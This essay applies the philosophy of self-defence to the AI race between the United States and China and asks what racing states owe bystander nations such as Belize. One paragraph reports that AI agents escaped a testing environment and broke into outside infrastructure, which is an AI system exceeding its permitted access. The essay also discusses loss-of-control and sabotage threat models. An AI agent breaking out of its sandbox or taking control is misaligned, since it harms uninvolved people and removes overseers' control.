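# Harm to bystander nations in defensive AI competition

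## What does it mean to harm bystander nations in an AI race?

A bystander nation is a country that neither threatens others with artificial intelligence nor competes for the lead in it, but whose people may be harmed by countries that do. The idea comes from the philosophy of self-defence, where one question is when someone under attack may kill or endanger an innocent person nearby. Governments and companies now compete to build more capable AI, and some writers on national security hold that a state must keep up to protect itself. If hurrying also makes a catastrophe more likely, a state that does so protects its own people partly by putting others at risk.

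Suppose the United States and China each hurry to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Each government would rather go slowly but believes the other leaves it no choice, so engineers in both countries skip months of safety work. Belize, a Central American country of roughly 400,000 people, trains no such systems, threatens neither power and has no vote in either country. Then the American project goes badly wrong and causes damage everywhere, including in Belize. The American government can argue that it acted in self-defence, which may be a good answer to China but is less obviously an answer to the Belizeans.

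Countries in roughly this position have begun to complain. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired that year's General Assembly debate. He said that 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, and that many asked who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. They also want the benefits. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, spoke of wider access to knowledge and better public services, provided that governments manage the technology well.

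Nobody has yet built superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still called it a theoretical possibility in October 2026, but added that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which is arguably the early stage of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened. Many people now expect such AI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has arrived.

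Racing means developing advanced AI faster than a state would otherwise think safe, so as not to lose to a rival. A defending state is one that races and says it does so to protect itself from a rival's lead. It fears that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate the others. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow.

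Some countries outside the lead are not clearly bystanders. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada among the "middle powers" that build no frontier systems of their own but are keeping their options open. On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes how such a country, too weak to compete or to make the superpowers stop, might ally with one of them and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. A country that then lends its ally money, land or chips has some part in the race. Taiwan already does, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Belize is a simpler case, which makes the moral argument easier to see.

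### The case for racing as self-defence

The best-known statement of the defensive case is a 2024 chapter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He does not set it out as a formal argument, nor does he discuss what a racing state owes to third countries. Reconstructed in the terms that philosophers use for self-defence, it goes like this:

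1. A rival's lead in advanced AI threatens us.
2. Racing averts the threat.
3. The threat is grave enough to justify the risks that racing brings.
4. Nothing less harmful would avert it.
5. Therefore we may race, even though racing puts other people at risk.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and the leader could then locate an enemy's nuclear submarines and destroy its deterrent before it could fire. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership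 intends, so his premise rests on what a rival could do with a lead and on a grim reading of how dictatorships have behaved.

The second premise, that racing averts the threat, holds only if the racer gets well ahead and stays there. Aschenbrenner regards a close race as the most dangerous situation of all, with both sides "barreling" through the critical months and no time to fix anything. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, part of which it could use for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one side can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

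A Chinese official could make the same five-line argument with the names exchanged, though Aschenbrenner would say that its first premise is true of only one side.

On gravity, Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. They want the tolerated risk to be thousands of times smaller, but their warning shows where the third premise can lead if someone treats defeat as nearly as bad as extinction. An official who takes that gamble risks the lives of Belizeans as well as those of the citizens who might prefer death to defeat.

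The fourth premise rests on pessimism about treaties. Aschenbrenner calls a safety agreement between Washington and Beijing "fanciful". In his view, the arms control of the 1980s worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, each side would have a strong reason to cheat and would expect the other to try. This argument depends heavily on the first premise. If a side could gain less by racing ahead in secret, there would be less reason to think an agreement must collapse.

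Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a further assumption, that anyone who may defend himself against an aggressor may also endanger people who are not the aggressor. A fight between two people with nobody else in range doesn't raise the question of whether a defender may endanger others.

### How a race could reach an uninvolved country

An AI race could harm bystander nations if people lost control of an AI system, if the rivals went to war or sabotaged each other, or if something went wrong while a company was training or testing a model.

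Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when developers hand AI research over to AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people might no longer be able to follow it. Developers could not run large trials of the later stages in advance, because a large trial would carry the same danger. If people start such a process at full speed, Hendrycks and colleagues expect loss of control by default.

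That is their judgement rather than a measurement, and Rendall and colleagues call the likelihood of a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) controversial. But the mechanism, if it works at all, does not depend on the nationality of the victims. The system would not have to be hostile, since it could pursue some other goal by taking resources that people need, as a dam builder floods an anthill. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

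*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing raises this danger almost by definition, because to race is to put being first ahead of reducing risk. Racing leaves less time to make systems safe, and secrecy makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%.

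Aschenbrenner himself expects a danger of war. He writes that incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous" in the early period, because whoever is behind will want to disable the leader's computing clusters while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues would use that incentive as a deterrent. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, by means ranging from corrupting a training run to striking a datacentre. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the reasoning into three steps: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage or attack the US effort, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If the United States does not back down, war may follow. Rendall and colleagues add that a race could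 push nuclear powers to automate launch decisions and could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting.

Even if no one targeted Belize, it could suffer from a nuclear exchange or from a cyberweapon that spread beyond its intended targets. Some third countries may have targets on their own soil, such as datacentres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes a photograph of a model of a datacentre under construction in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, an American-led AI building programme.

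Accidents in training and testing are smaller, and they have already happened. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. No one permanently lost control in either case, and Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese model. The incidents show that a test in one country can intrude on people in another who never agreed to it. The reports do not establish whether competition with China had anything to do with them.

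Leaders also disagree about whether the larger dangers exist. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres warning that a race to the bottom on safety could end in a "gigantic disaster at global level", just after President Donald Trump had called the threat a hoax. If Trump is right, bystander nations have little to object to. But his view does not help the defensive argument much, because if AI is less capable than feared, the rival's AI is less of a threat too.

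The quantity that matters morally is added risk, the increase in the chance of catastrophe that racing causes:

Added risk = P(catastrophe if the state races) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

With invented numbers, if the chance of harm to a bystander such as Belize is 5% when the United States races and 3% when it holds back, American racing adds two percentage points of risk. The 3% remains because China may race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a state's conduct affects how likely its adversary is to race, so any Chinese racing that the American effort provokes belongs in the 5%. The added risk could also be negative. If Aschenbrenner is right that a comfortable American lead is the safest path for the world, Belize benefits from the effort that produces that lead and has no complaint on this score. Much of the dispute over racing is about whether American racing raises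 or lowers the risk to bystanders.

### Who is doing the racing?

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so it is a simplification to say that states are racing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way and that many of the world's most powerful corporations are paying for them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to launch such a programme itself. Washington has mostly permitted and encouraged AI development instead. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Trump told the UN General Assembly, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a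 government determined to win above all else would be unlikely to do. China regulates algorithms and training data more closely, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

Many philosophers think causing harm directly is harder to justify than enabling someone else to cause it, and this distinction has some moral weight. A government that merely allows a company to take risks might appeal to it, but not while also claiming self-defence. If the government claims that the national interest requires the companies' pace, it adopts that pace as policy. A company that races for profit also cannot use the state's excuse without further argument.

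### Murder and Trolley

Two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, substantially revised September 2026) show the difference between an attacker and a bystander. In one, called Murder, Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy, and Victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks Victim may throw it. The greater good cannot be the reason, because killing one person to save one does not leave more people alive. The usual explanation is that Attacker is liable, meaning that in these circumstances he lacks the right that normally protects him against such harm, typically because he is responsible for an unjust threat. He has no complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back.

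The justification is different in Trolley, a case Judith Jarvis Thomson adapted from Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five innocent people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think she may divert it, even though the workman has done nothing to lose his rights. This is a lesser-evil justification, which permits infringing an innocent person's right when doing so prevents greater harm. Because the right persists, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done. Most people also think someone owes compensation to the victims or their families.

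No published work appears to apply this literature on bystanders to AI racing at length. Rendall and colleagues come closest, but they argue mainly from the shared interest of China and the United States in avoiding a race, not from the rights of third countries. The application to Belize therefore extends the philosophers' cases, and none of them has given a verdict on it.

Extending the individual case to an AI race seems fairly safe, within limits. If a rival's bid for dominance is an unjust threat, its leaders may be liable in the way that Attacker is. The Belizeans are not liable on any of the main accounts, because those accounts begin with someone who poses or contributes to a threat. So if a defending state may endanger them, the permission must differ from the one in Murder. It could be a lesser-evil justification, as in Trolley. Some philosophers would add an agent-relative prerogative,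 a permission to give extra weight to one's own interests or to those of people close to one.

Even a genuine defender must meet two requirements, proportionality and necessity. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm it may do to people who are liable to some harm, and wide proportionality, which is much stricter, limits how much it may do to people who are not. Necessity requires it to use the morally least bad means available. A state that met both requirements while endangering Belize would be what philosophers call a justified threatener, meaning that it would have a sound justification for an act that threatens people who are not liable. The Belizeans would still have their rights against the harm, and some philosophers hold that people in their position may defend those rights by force.

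## Is a rival's AI lead a threat that justifies defensive harm?

The right of self-defence depends on an unjust threat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a threat to which the prospective victim is not liable. Attacker poses such a threat in the case called Murder. A rival's lead in AI is harder to classify, because being ahead of another state is not yet an action against it. When Aschenbrenner treats a rival's lead as a threat, he could mean that it gives the rival a power it might misuse, that the rival plans to use it to dominate others, or that the rival may lose control of its own system. Each of these would endanger a defending state, but that alone does not make the rival liable to defensive harm.

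### Power, plans and accidents

Suppose China were well ahead in AI and had no plan to use its lead against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that other states still could not safely trust it. Their example has the US in the lead: Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. IAPS explains that such a promise would be hard to make credible because, once a state had a decisive advantage, the usual international pressures could no longer hold it to its word.

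So the weaker state would be vulnerable. But a capacity to do harm is a poor ground for liability, since every strong state has one. Jeff McMahan makes a similar point about the Iraq War in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent wars of aggression and its threatening language. Critics observed that much the same was true of the United States, yet nobody in the administration would have agreed that Iraq could attack America in self-defence. If a lead in AI made its holder liable, most of the world could already claim a right of defence against the United States. Philosophers in the republican tradition, who think that living at another's mercy is a wrong even if the other is kind, might accept part of that conclusion. But a state that responds by trying to get ahead itself puts everyone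 else, including the Belizeans, at its mercy.

Experts also differ in their forecasts of how much power a lead would bring. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. IAPS thinks that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become insurmountable once AI does AI research without human help.

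The danger that the rival loses control of its system is a better candidate for an unjust threat, even if the rival intends no harm. In the case known as Conscientious Driver, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of her own and will kill Victim unless he blows up the car with her in it. McMahan holds that she is liable to be killed because she knew that driving is risky and chose to do it. Those who tie liability to blame disagree. Jonathan Quong also thinks she is not liable, because prudent driving benefits people overall and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A government that hurries its engineers past safety work isn't being prudent, so it can't use Quong's defence, and it may well be to blame too.

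Yet this argument gives little support to racing. A second hurried project adds to the risk of losing control of AI, unless the state running it can win by a wide margin and then slow everyone down. The argument also applies to the defending state's own project. If a reckless Chinese programme poses an unjust threat to Americans, a reckless American programme poses the same kind of threat to Belizeans.

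That leaves a plan to dominate, which is closest to what Attacker does in Murder. A government that intended to disarm and subjugate its neighbours as soon as its AI allowed would be responsible for an unjust threat if anyone is. But its attack would be some years away, and other governments would have to guess at the plan.

### Pre-emption and prevention

McMahan distinguishes three uses of force that politicians often confuse. Defence repels an attack in progress, pre-emptive defence stops an imminent one, and preventive defence deals with an expected threat that is not imminent. Lawyers disagree about whether pre-emption is ever legal, but he says it is uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal. He classes the Six Day War of 1967 as pre-emptive and complains that the Bush administration claimed a right to preventive war while calling it pre-emption.

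Racing to forestall a rival's lead is preventive in this sense, and the threat is more remote for the United States than for China. Trump insists that "we are leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues report. If so, a Chinese official can point to an existing American lead, while American racing aims to prevent a Chinese lead that does not exist, which might in turn produce a future threat.

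McMahan thinks defensive harm can be justified before an attack begins. Nobody can defend himself against harm that has already happened, so in one sense all defence is preventive. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming, and other evidence could be as strong. In his Paralysis Case, you have an illness that will soon leave you temporarily paralysed. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find his detailed plans in a diary. The police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. If killing him now is the only way to survive, McMahan thinks you may do it, even though the attack is at least a week away.

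Strong evidence isn't enough by itself, though. In McMahan's Future Killer Case, doctors discover that a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Perhaps society may confine him, but because he has committed no crime, doing so would wrong him and society would owe him compensation. Confining the enemy with the diary would not wrong him, because he has done something to make himself liable. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, thinks this idea of liability best explains how Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, and other classical writers on just war saw preventive defence.

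McMahan describes three ways to become liable before attacking anyone. The first is to commit an offence that makes a later attack more likely. His example is Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships in 1967. The second is to begin planning an attack, like the enemy with the diary. The third is more controversial. McMahan thinks that merely forming the intention to kill can be enough, because it raises the victim's objective risk of being killed.

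McMahan's best example of planning is Osirak, the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Iraq said it wanted electricity, but it had vast reserves of oil, and an official Baghdad newspaper had written that the reactor was meant to be used against "the Zionist enemy". The reactor was about to start up, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive material. Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers building it were away, and he counts the lack of innocent targets as an important feature of the case. A state in an AI race cannot spare third parties in this way.

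On McMahan's account, a rival with only a large AI lead would be like the boy, while a rival whose leaders had drawn up a plan to disarm other countries would be like the enemy with the diary. The main obstacle to justifying defensive harm would then be the weakness of the evidence. One man's diary may be a good guide to what he will do, but a state is harder to predict because its many officials have conflicting aims and face pressure from many directions. McMahan invites readers to look at last year's newspapers and count how many predictions about the behaviour of states came true. Preventive war also mostly harms soldiers, who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. He concludes that preventive war could be just in principle but that states will very rarely be able to justify it.

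McMahan's later essay *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* considers what follows if the targets are not liable. The only justification left would be what McMahan calls necessity and other philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. The harms of war are nearly certain and the harms it might prevent are speculative, so those it might prevent would have to be near-apocalyptic to outweigh the harms of war. Most wars fall far short of that. Advocates of racing might reply that their case is a rare exception, since they fear the permanent subjugation of the free world. That is a fair reply, but racing also risks near-apocalyptic harms, so the size of the stakes doesn't favour either side.

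Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, are more open to preventive force. They start from the basic rights of all people, not only the citizens of one country, and they think that waiting has drawbacks as well as benefits. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop. Because they worry about states judging their own cause, they propose that a state wanting to use preventive force make a contract with a diverse group of other states, put its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body judge its conduct afterwards. That body could penalise the state if its claims proved false or its use of force disproportionate. States that had opposed justified action could also face sanctions. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition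 of democracies.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about military action. If their scheme were extended to AI racing, countries like Belize could hear the evidence for the danger cited as the reason for putting them at risk. No racing government has offered them this. One might object that a state in a race can't stop to make a public case, let alone reveal how it knows about its rival. But the states Buchanan and Keohane had in mind also faced urgent threats and kept secrets, and the two writers still thought the safeguards were worth the delay.

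### When the defence is a technology

Much of the case against preventive war is about attacking people who have not done anything yet. A state does not attack anyone by training a better AI model than its rival, so McMahan's objections may seem not to apply to racing at all.

Racing to develop AI, when it goes safely, does not infringe the rival's rights. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, agree with the philosopher Cécile Fabre that a state may keep an army ready to protect people's basic rights, and they think it may be justified in developing weapons that use AI. A state needs no proof of an enemy's plans before it buys tanks, and presumably it needs none before it trains a language model.

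If a state responds to China's AI lead by building its own AI instead of attacking, the appeal to self-defence hardly matters between the two competitors. The state needs to justify the risk to everybody else, and the guilt of China's leaders, however great, would not make people in bystander nations such as Belize liable to be harmed. Building avoids deliberately killing Chinese soldiers who may be innocent, but it may endanger far more people who are certainly innocent.

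Davidovic and Regan draw on *jus ante bellum*, a small branch of just war theory about the ethics of preparing for war. They infer that a state must not deploy AI-enabled weapons without rigorous testing, or develop them in ways that frighten other states into deploying theirs untested. A state that tests its own weapons carefully could therefore still act wrongly if its programme caused a panic elsewhere. They recommend measures to build confidence between rivals and careful language about military preparations. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, does not follow the second recommendation.

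A superintelligence would be much broader than the systems Davidovic and Regan have in mind, such as a program that identifies targets from images, but their reasons for requiring testing seem to apply to it too. They worry about systems that people cannot fully understand, that fail unpredictably outside the conditions in which they were trained, and that might draw states into a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. If a missile system needs testing for these reasons, an AI that might escape human control altogether needs at least as much. Racing comes close to directly breaching that requirement, since it trades safety for speed.

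### Can the pursuit of superintelligence be an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They were defending Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal based on the threat of sabotage, which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had criticised earlier in 2025. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, the RAND researchers called that threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and its rival is trying to keep some balance of power.

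RAND's description of the sabotage as unilateral and coercive does little to settle whether it is justified. Someone who fights off a mugger also acts unilaterally and coercively, and we don't usually blame him. The critics need to show that the sabotage does not respond to an unjust threat, or that it is disproportionate or unnecessary. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might strike too early because it had poor intelligence about its rival's progress, which is the problem of evidence that McMahan raises. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes with any race to superintelligence.

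Their position depends on what "pursuing dominance" means. If it means carrying out a plan to subjugate other states, they are probably right that this can make the leaders behind it liable. If it means building a system that would make domination possible, they are again treating power as a threat. They admit that governments do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the implications. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a prediction that people will come to regard something as an act of war is not a reason to think it is one.

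They do suggest one sign that outsiders might be able to observe, namely a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. Running such a fleet would be an act rather than a disposition, and anyone who ordered it would know that it might end in loss of control, so it would make a better basis for liability than the size of a lead. But it would be stronger evidence of recklessness than of an intention to dominate, and it would be reckless whichever country did it.

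The claim that trying to reach superintelligence first is an act of war also undermines the case for racing in self-defence, because a state that races to protect itself commits the same act. Its rival could then invoke self-defence too, and sabotage its datacentres with some justification. The defending state would have to argue that its own bid is innocent because its aims are good, but its rival would make the same argument.

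### The evidence about China

There is little public evidence that China plans to dominate others through AI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported finding neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which stands to gain from lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

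This story could be true even though it serves the interests of those telling it. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their judgement is explicitly about how China talks and behaves in public, and a government that wanted to win secretly would not announce it. They also have a position to defend, since their paper argues against racing. Still, the absence of public signs is some evidence against a secret effort, because a very large AI programme needs chips, power stations and thousands of staff, and would be difficult to hide completely.

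IAPS offers a different reason for doubt. A larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. This might mean that China isn't racing, though IAPS also mentions that it could be looking for another route, perhaps one that needs fewer chips.

Even good evidence that China was racing would not show that it meant to dominate anyone. It might be racing for the same reason Americans give, fear of what the other side will do with a lead. Each government could wrongly take the other's racing as proof of hostility. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, in which case American fear of a race would have helped to cause one. For now, the evidence falls well short of the diary in the Paralysis Case. It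 gives a cautious government reason to watch China closely and do safety research quickly, but it does not strongly support the claim that China's leaders have already made themselves liable.

### If a state reasonably but wrongly believes it is threatened

A government might nevertheless have good reason to believe that its rival plans to dominate it, and be mistaken. Philosophers discuss such errors using a case called Mistake. A homeowner has seen on the news that a dangerous murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, breaks down near her house and rings the bell to ask to use her phone. She mistakes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him.

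Homeowner isn't to blame for attacking the twin, since anyone with her evidence might have done the same. But he has done nothing to lose his rights, and most accounts of liability hold that she is liable. On the responsibility account, she took a moral risk, so it is fairer for her to bear the resulting harm than for him to. Quong holds that she is liable because she treats the twin as if he lacked a right that he has. She escapes liability only on accounts that require blame. Vallentyne also argues, in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, that force may be permissible against somebody who reasonably but falsely believes that he is acting permissibly, so long as it reduces the harm from such wrongs. Similarly, if a state sabotaged a peaceful rival that it had mistaken for a threat, its good faith might excuse it but would not cancel the rival's right to protect itself.

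The Belizeans are like a neighbour who happens to be standing behind the twin when Homeowner fires, since nobody mistakes them for the enemy. No philosopher seems to have discussed this variation in connection with AI, but the case against the shooter looks at least as strong. A lesser-evil justification requires that the act really prevent a greater evil, and if there was no murderer at the door, endangering the neighbour prevented none. At most, Homeowner's act was permissible relative to her evidence, and the neighbour can still complain that she wronged him.

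On Quong's account, a state that wrongly thinks it has a lesser-evil justification for endangering Belize would not be liable to defensive harm. Such a state accepts that Belizeans have rights but thinks the danger from its rival outweighs them, so it has made no mistake about who has rights. David Clark regards this result as a flaw, and the Belizean case suggests that he is right. It would be strange if a government became less answerable to the people it endangered because it acknowledged their rights before wrongly overriding them.

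Governments might object that comparing them to gamblers is unfair. In a variation on Mistake, the escaped man is a notorious child-killer and Homeowner believes she must shoot to save her child. Gamblers usually have a choice, whereas she is doing what, on her evidence, is her duty. A government that believes it must protect its citizens from domination is in a similar position. This makes it harder to call the government reckless, but it gives the neighbour no reason to accept being shot.

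Other differences count against the government. Homeowner has a few seconds and no way to check who is at the door, while a state has years, intelligence agencies and the option of asking other countries to examine its evidence. If it relied on warnings from companies that profit from racing without checking them, its belief would be hard to call reasonable. The invasion of Iraq is a warning of this risk. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) records that the occupiers found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and McMahan denies that there had been good reason to expect any.

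Finally, a state may have caused its rival's mistake. McMahan imagines someone who makes a credible threat as a bluff and provokes his victim into defensive action. McMahan thinks the bluffer bears the main responsibility for the resulting danger and may not defend himself unless the victim's response is out of proportion to the apparent threat. If American leaders boasted, without meaning it, that they would dominate the world through AI, and China raced because it believed them, the Americans could not call China's racing an unprovoked threat.

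## When may a defender kill an innocent bystander?

Even if China's leaders had made themselves liable to defensive harm, the United States would still owe the Belizeans a justification for harming them. Philosophers have argued for decades about innocent people in their position, mostly by inventing cases and changing one detail at a time. The cases are often silly, but they separate considerations that are mixed together in real life.

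### Substituting, using and riding roughshod

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) begins with people whom a defender may kill. A man who hates you is trying to run you over with a truck, and you can stop him only by blowing it up. Thomson thinks you may, even if the driver is blameless because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily crazy. She thinks you may also kill a fat man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff above your house. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die, but you can move your awning so that he falls to his death instead. Thomson argues that each of these people will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, so he has no right not to be killed by you.

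A bystander isn't about to kill anyone, and Thomson describes three ways a defender might kill one. You could make him a substitute for yourself, by turning a runaway trolley away from you and onto a track where he is standing. You could use him, by shooting a heavy man on a footbridge so that his body falls and stops the trolley. Or you could ride roughshod over him, by fleeing a gunman across a bridge that holds only one person, which would topple the man already on it into the valley. Thomson thinks all three are wrong when you would be saving only yourself, because the man keeps his right not to be killed even if killing him would save you.

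Racing to build AI best fits the category of riding roughshod over a bystander. The engineers don't need the Belizeans and aren't trying to shift a danger onto them, but they go ahead as if the Belizeans weren't there. Thomson's test for use is to imagine that the bystander vanishes just before you act. If you would then have no defence, you needed him. Racing isn't use, because an American AI project would run equally well if Belize did not exist. Nor is it clearly substitution, which moves a danger from the defender to somebody else, because a runaway AI built in California would endanger Californians too.

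In another of Thomson's cases, which is even closer, you cannot turn the trolley, but you can blow it up with an antitank gun, and the blast will kill someone standing beside the track. She doubts that anyone could plausibly forbid turning the trolley onto one person but allow blowing it up.

Even this case differs from racing, because the blast that kills the bystander also saves you. If an American project ran out of control, the Belizeans would die and the Americans would probably die with them. A better comparison would be a home-made bomb that may stop the trolley or blow up the whole neighbourhood. It counts for something that a defender who throws it shares the danger and isn't merely shifting it onto others. But his neighbours didn't choose to take that risk.

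### Can innocent people lose their protection?

The fat man in Thomson's case did nothing. If she is right that you may kill him, bad luck can make people lose their protection against being killed. *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (Otsuka, 1994) rejects this conclusion, and its argument has become one of the main reasons to think that liability depends on responsibility.

On the responsibility account, even a blameless person can become liable, as the homeowner in Mistake does. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, gives a similar example. You are about to shake a foreign dignitary's hand when someone projects a hologram of a pistol onto yours. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, draws a real pistol to shoot you. Otsuka thinks you may kill her to save yourself, because she is in control of what she does and knows that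 shooting people is dangerous. He compares her to a gambler who loses his money at roulette and cannot complain of unfairness in the way that somebody hit by a meteorite can. A government that races is like the gambler because it chose to take a risk, while the Belizeans are like the person hit by the meteorite.

Otsuka argues from three cases that an innocent threat has the same moral standing as a bystander. In the first, a runaway trolley will run you over unless you destroy it with a grenade, but the grenade will also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. He thinks you may not throw it. In the second, she is inside the trolley, and he doesn't see how moving her there could make it permissible to kill her. In the third, there is no trolley. You are trapped at the bottom of a well, and a tornado hurls her down it toward you. If you may not kill her when she is inside the object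 that will crush you, Otsuka doesn't see why you may kill her when her own body will crush you.

Most people's first reaction is that you may kill the falling person to save yourself. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, shares this reaction but defends Otsuka's conclusion that you may not. He thinks we react this way because we confuse having an excuse with having permission, and because we wrongly apply our judgements about guilty attackers, who are much more common, to innocent people.

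In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Helen Frowe replies that Otsuka overlooks how the defender kills. She relies on Warren Quinn's distinction between exploitative killing, which takes advantage of the victim's presence (shooting the man on the footbridge to stop a trolley), and eliminative killing, which removes a problem the victim poses (killing someone who is falling on you). On Frowe's definitions, anyone whom a defender would kill by clearing a path or as a side effect counts as some sort of threat, so killing a bystander is always exploitative and therefore harder to justify than killing an innocent threat.

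McMahan objects that this is largely a dispute about words. Most people would call the children in a hospital next to a bombed arms factory bystanders, whatever Frowe's definitions imply. The argument also doesn't depend on the word. Knocking the man off the narrow bridge is eliminative, since you would be better off if he weren't there, and Frowe agrees that you may not do it to save one person. So she needs another reason why you may kill the person falling down the well. Her reason is that the falling person will herself kill you, and that we have an especially strong duty to prevent our own bodies from killing people. McMahan replies that someone blown down a well by the wind cannot have a duty not to fall.

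Another of McMahan's cases challenges Frowe's view. The falling person lands on Victim, who survives but will soon die of a damaged organ. A surgeon could save him by taking the same organ from her, which would kill her. McMahan thinks the surgeon clearly may not do this. But then it is odd to say that the surgeon would have been permitted to kill her while she was falling, since in both cases he would be killing her to stop her fall from killing Victim. Frowe can answer that taking the organ exploits her and killing her in mid-air does not. The strength of that answer depends on how much this difference matters morally.

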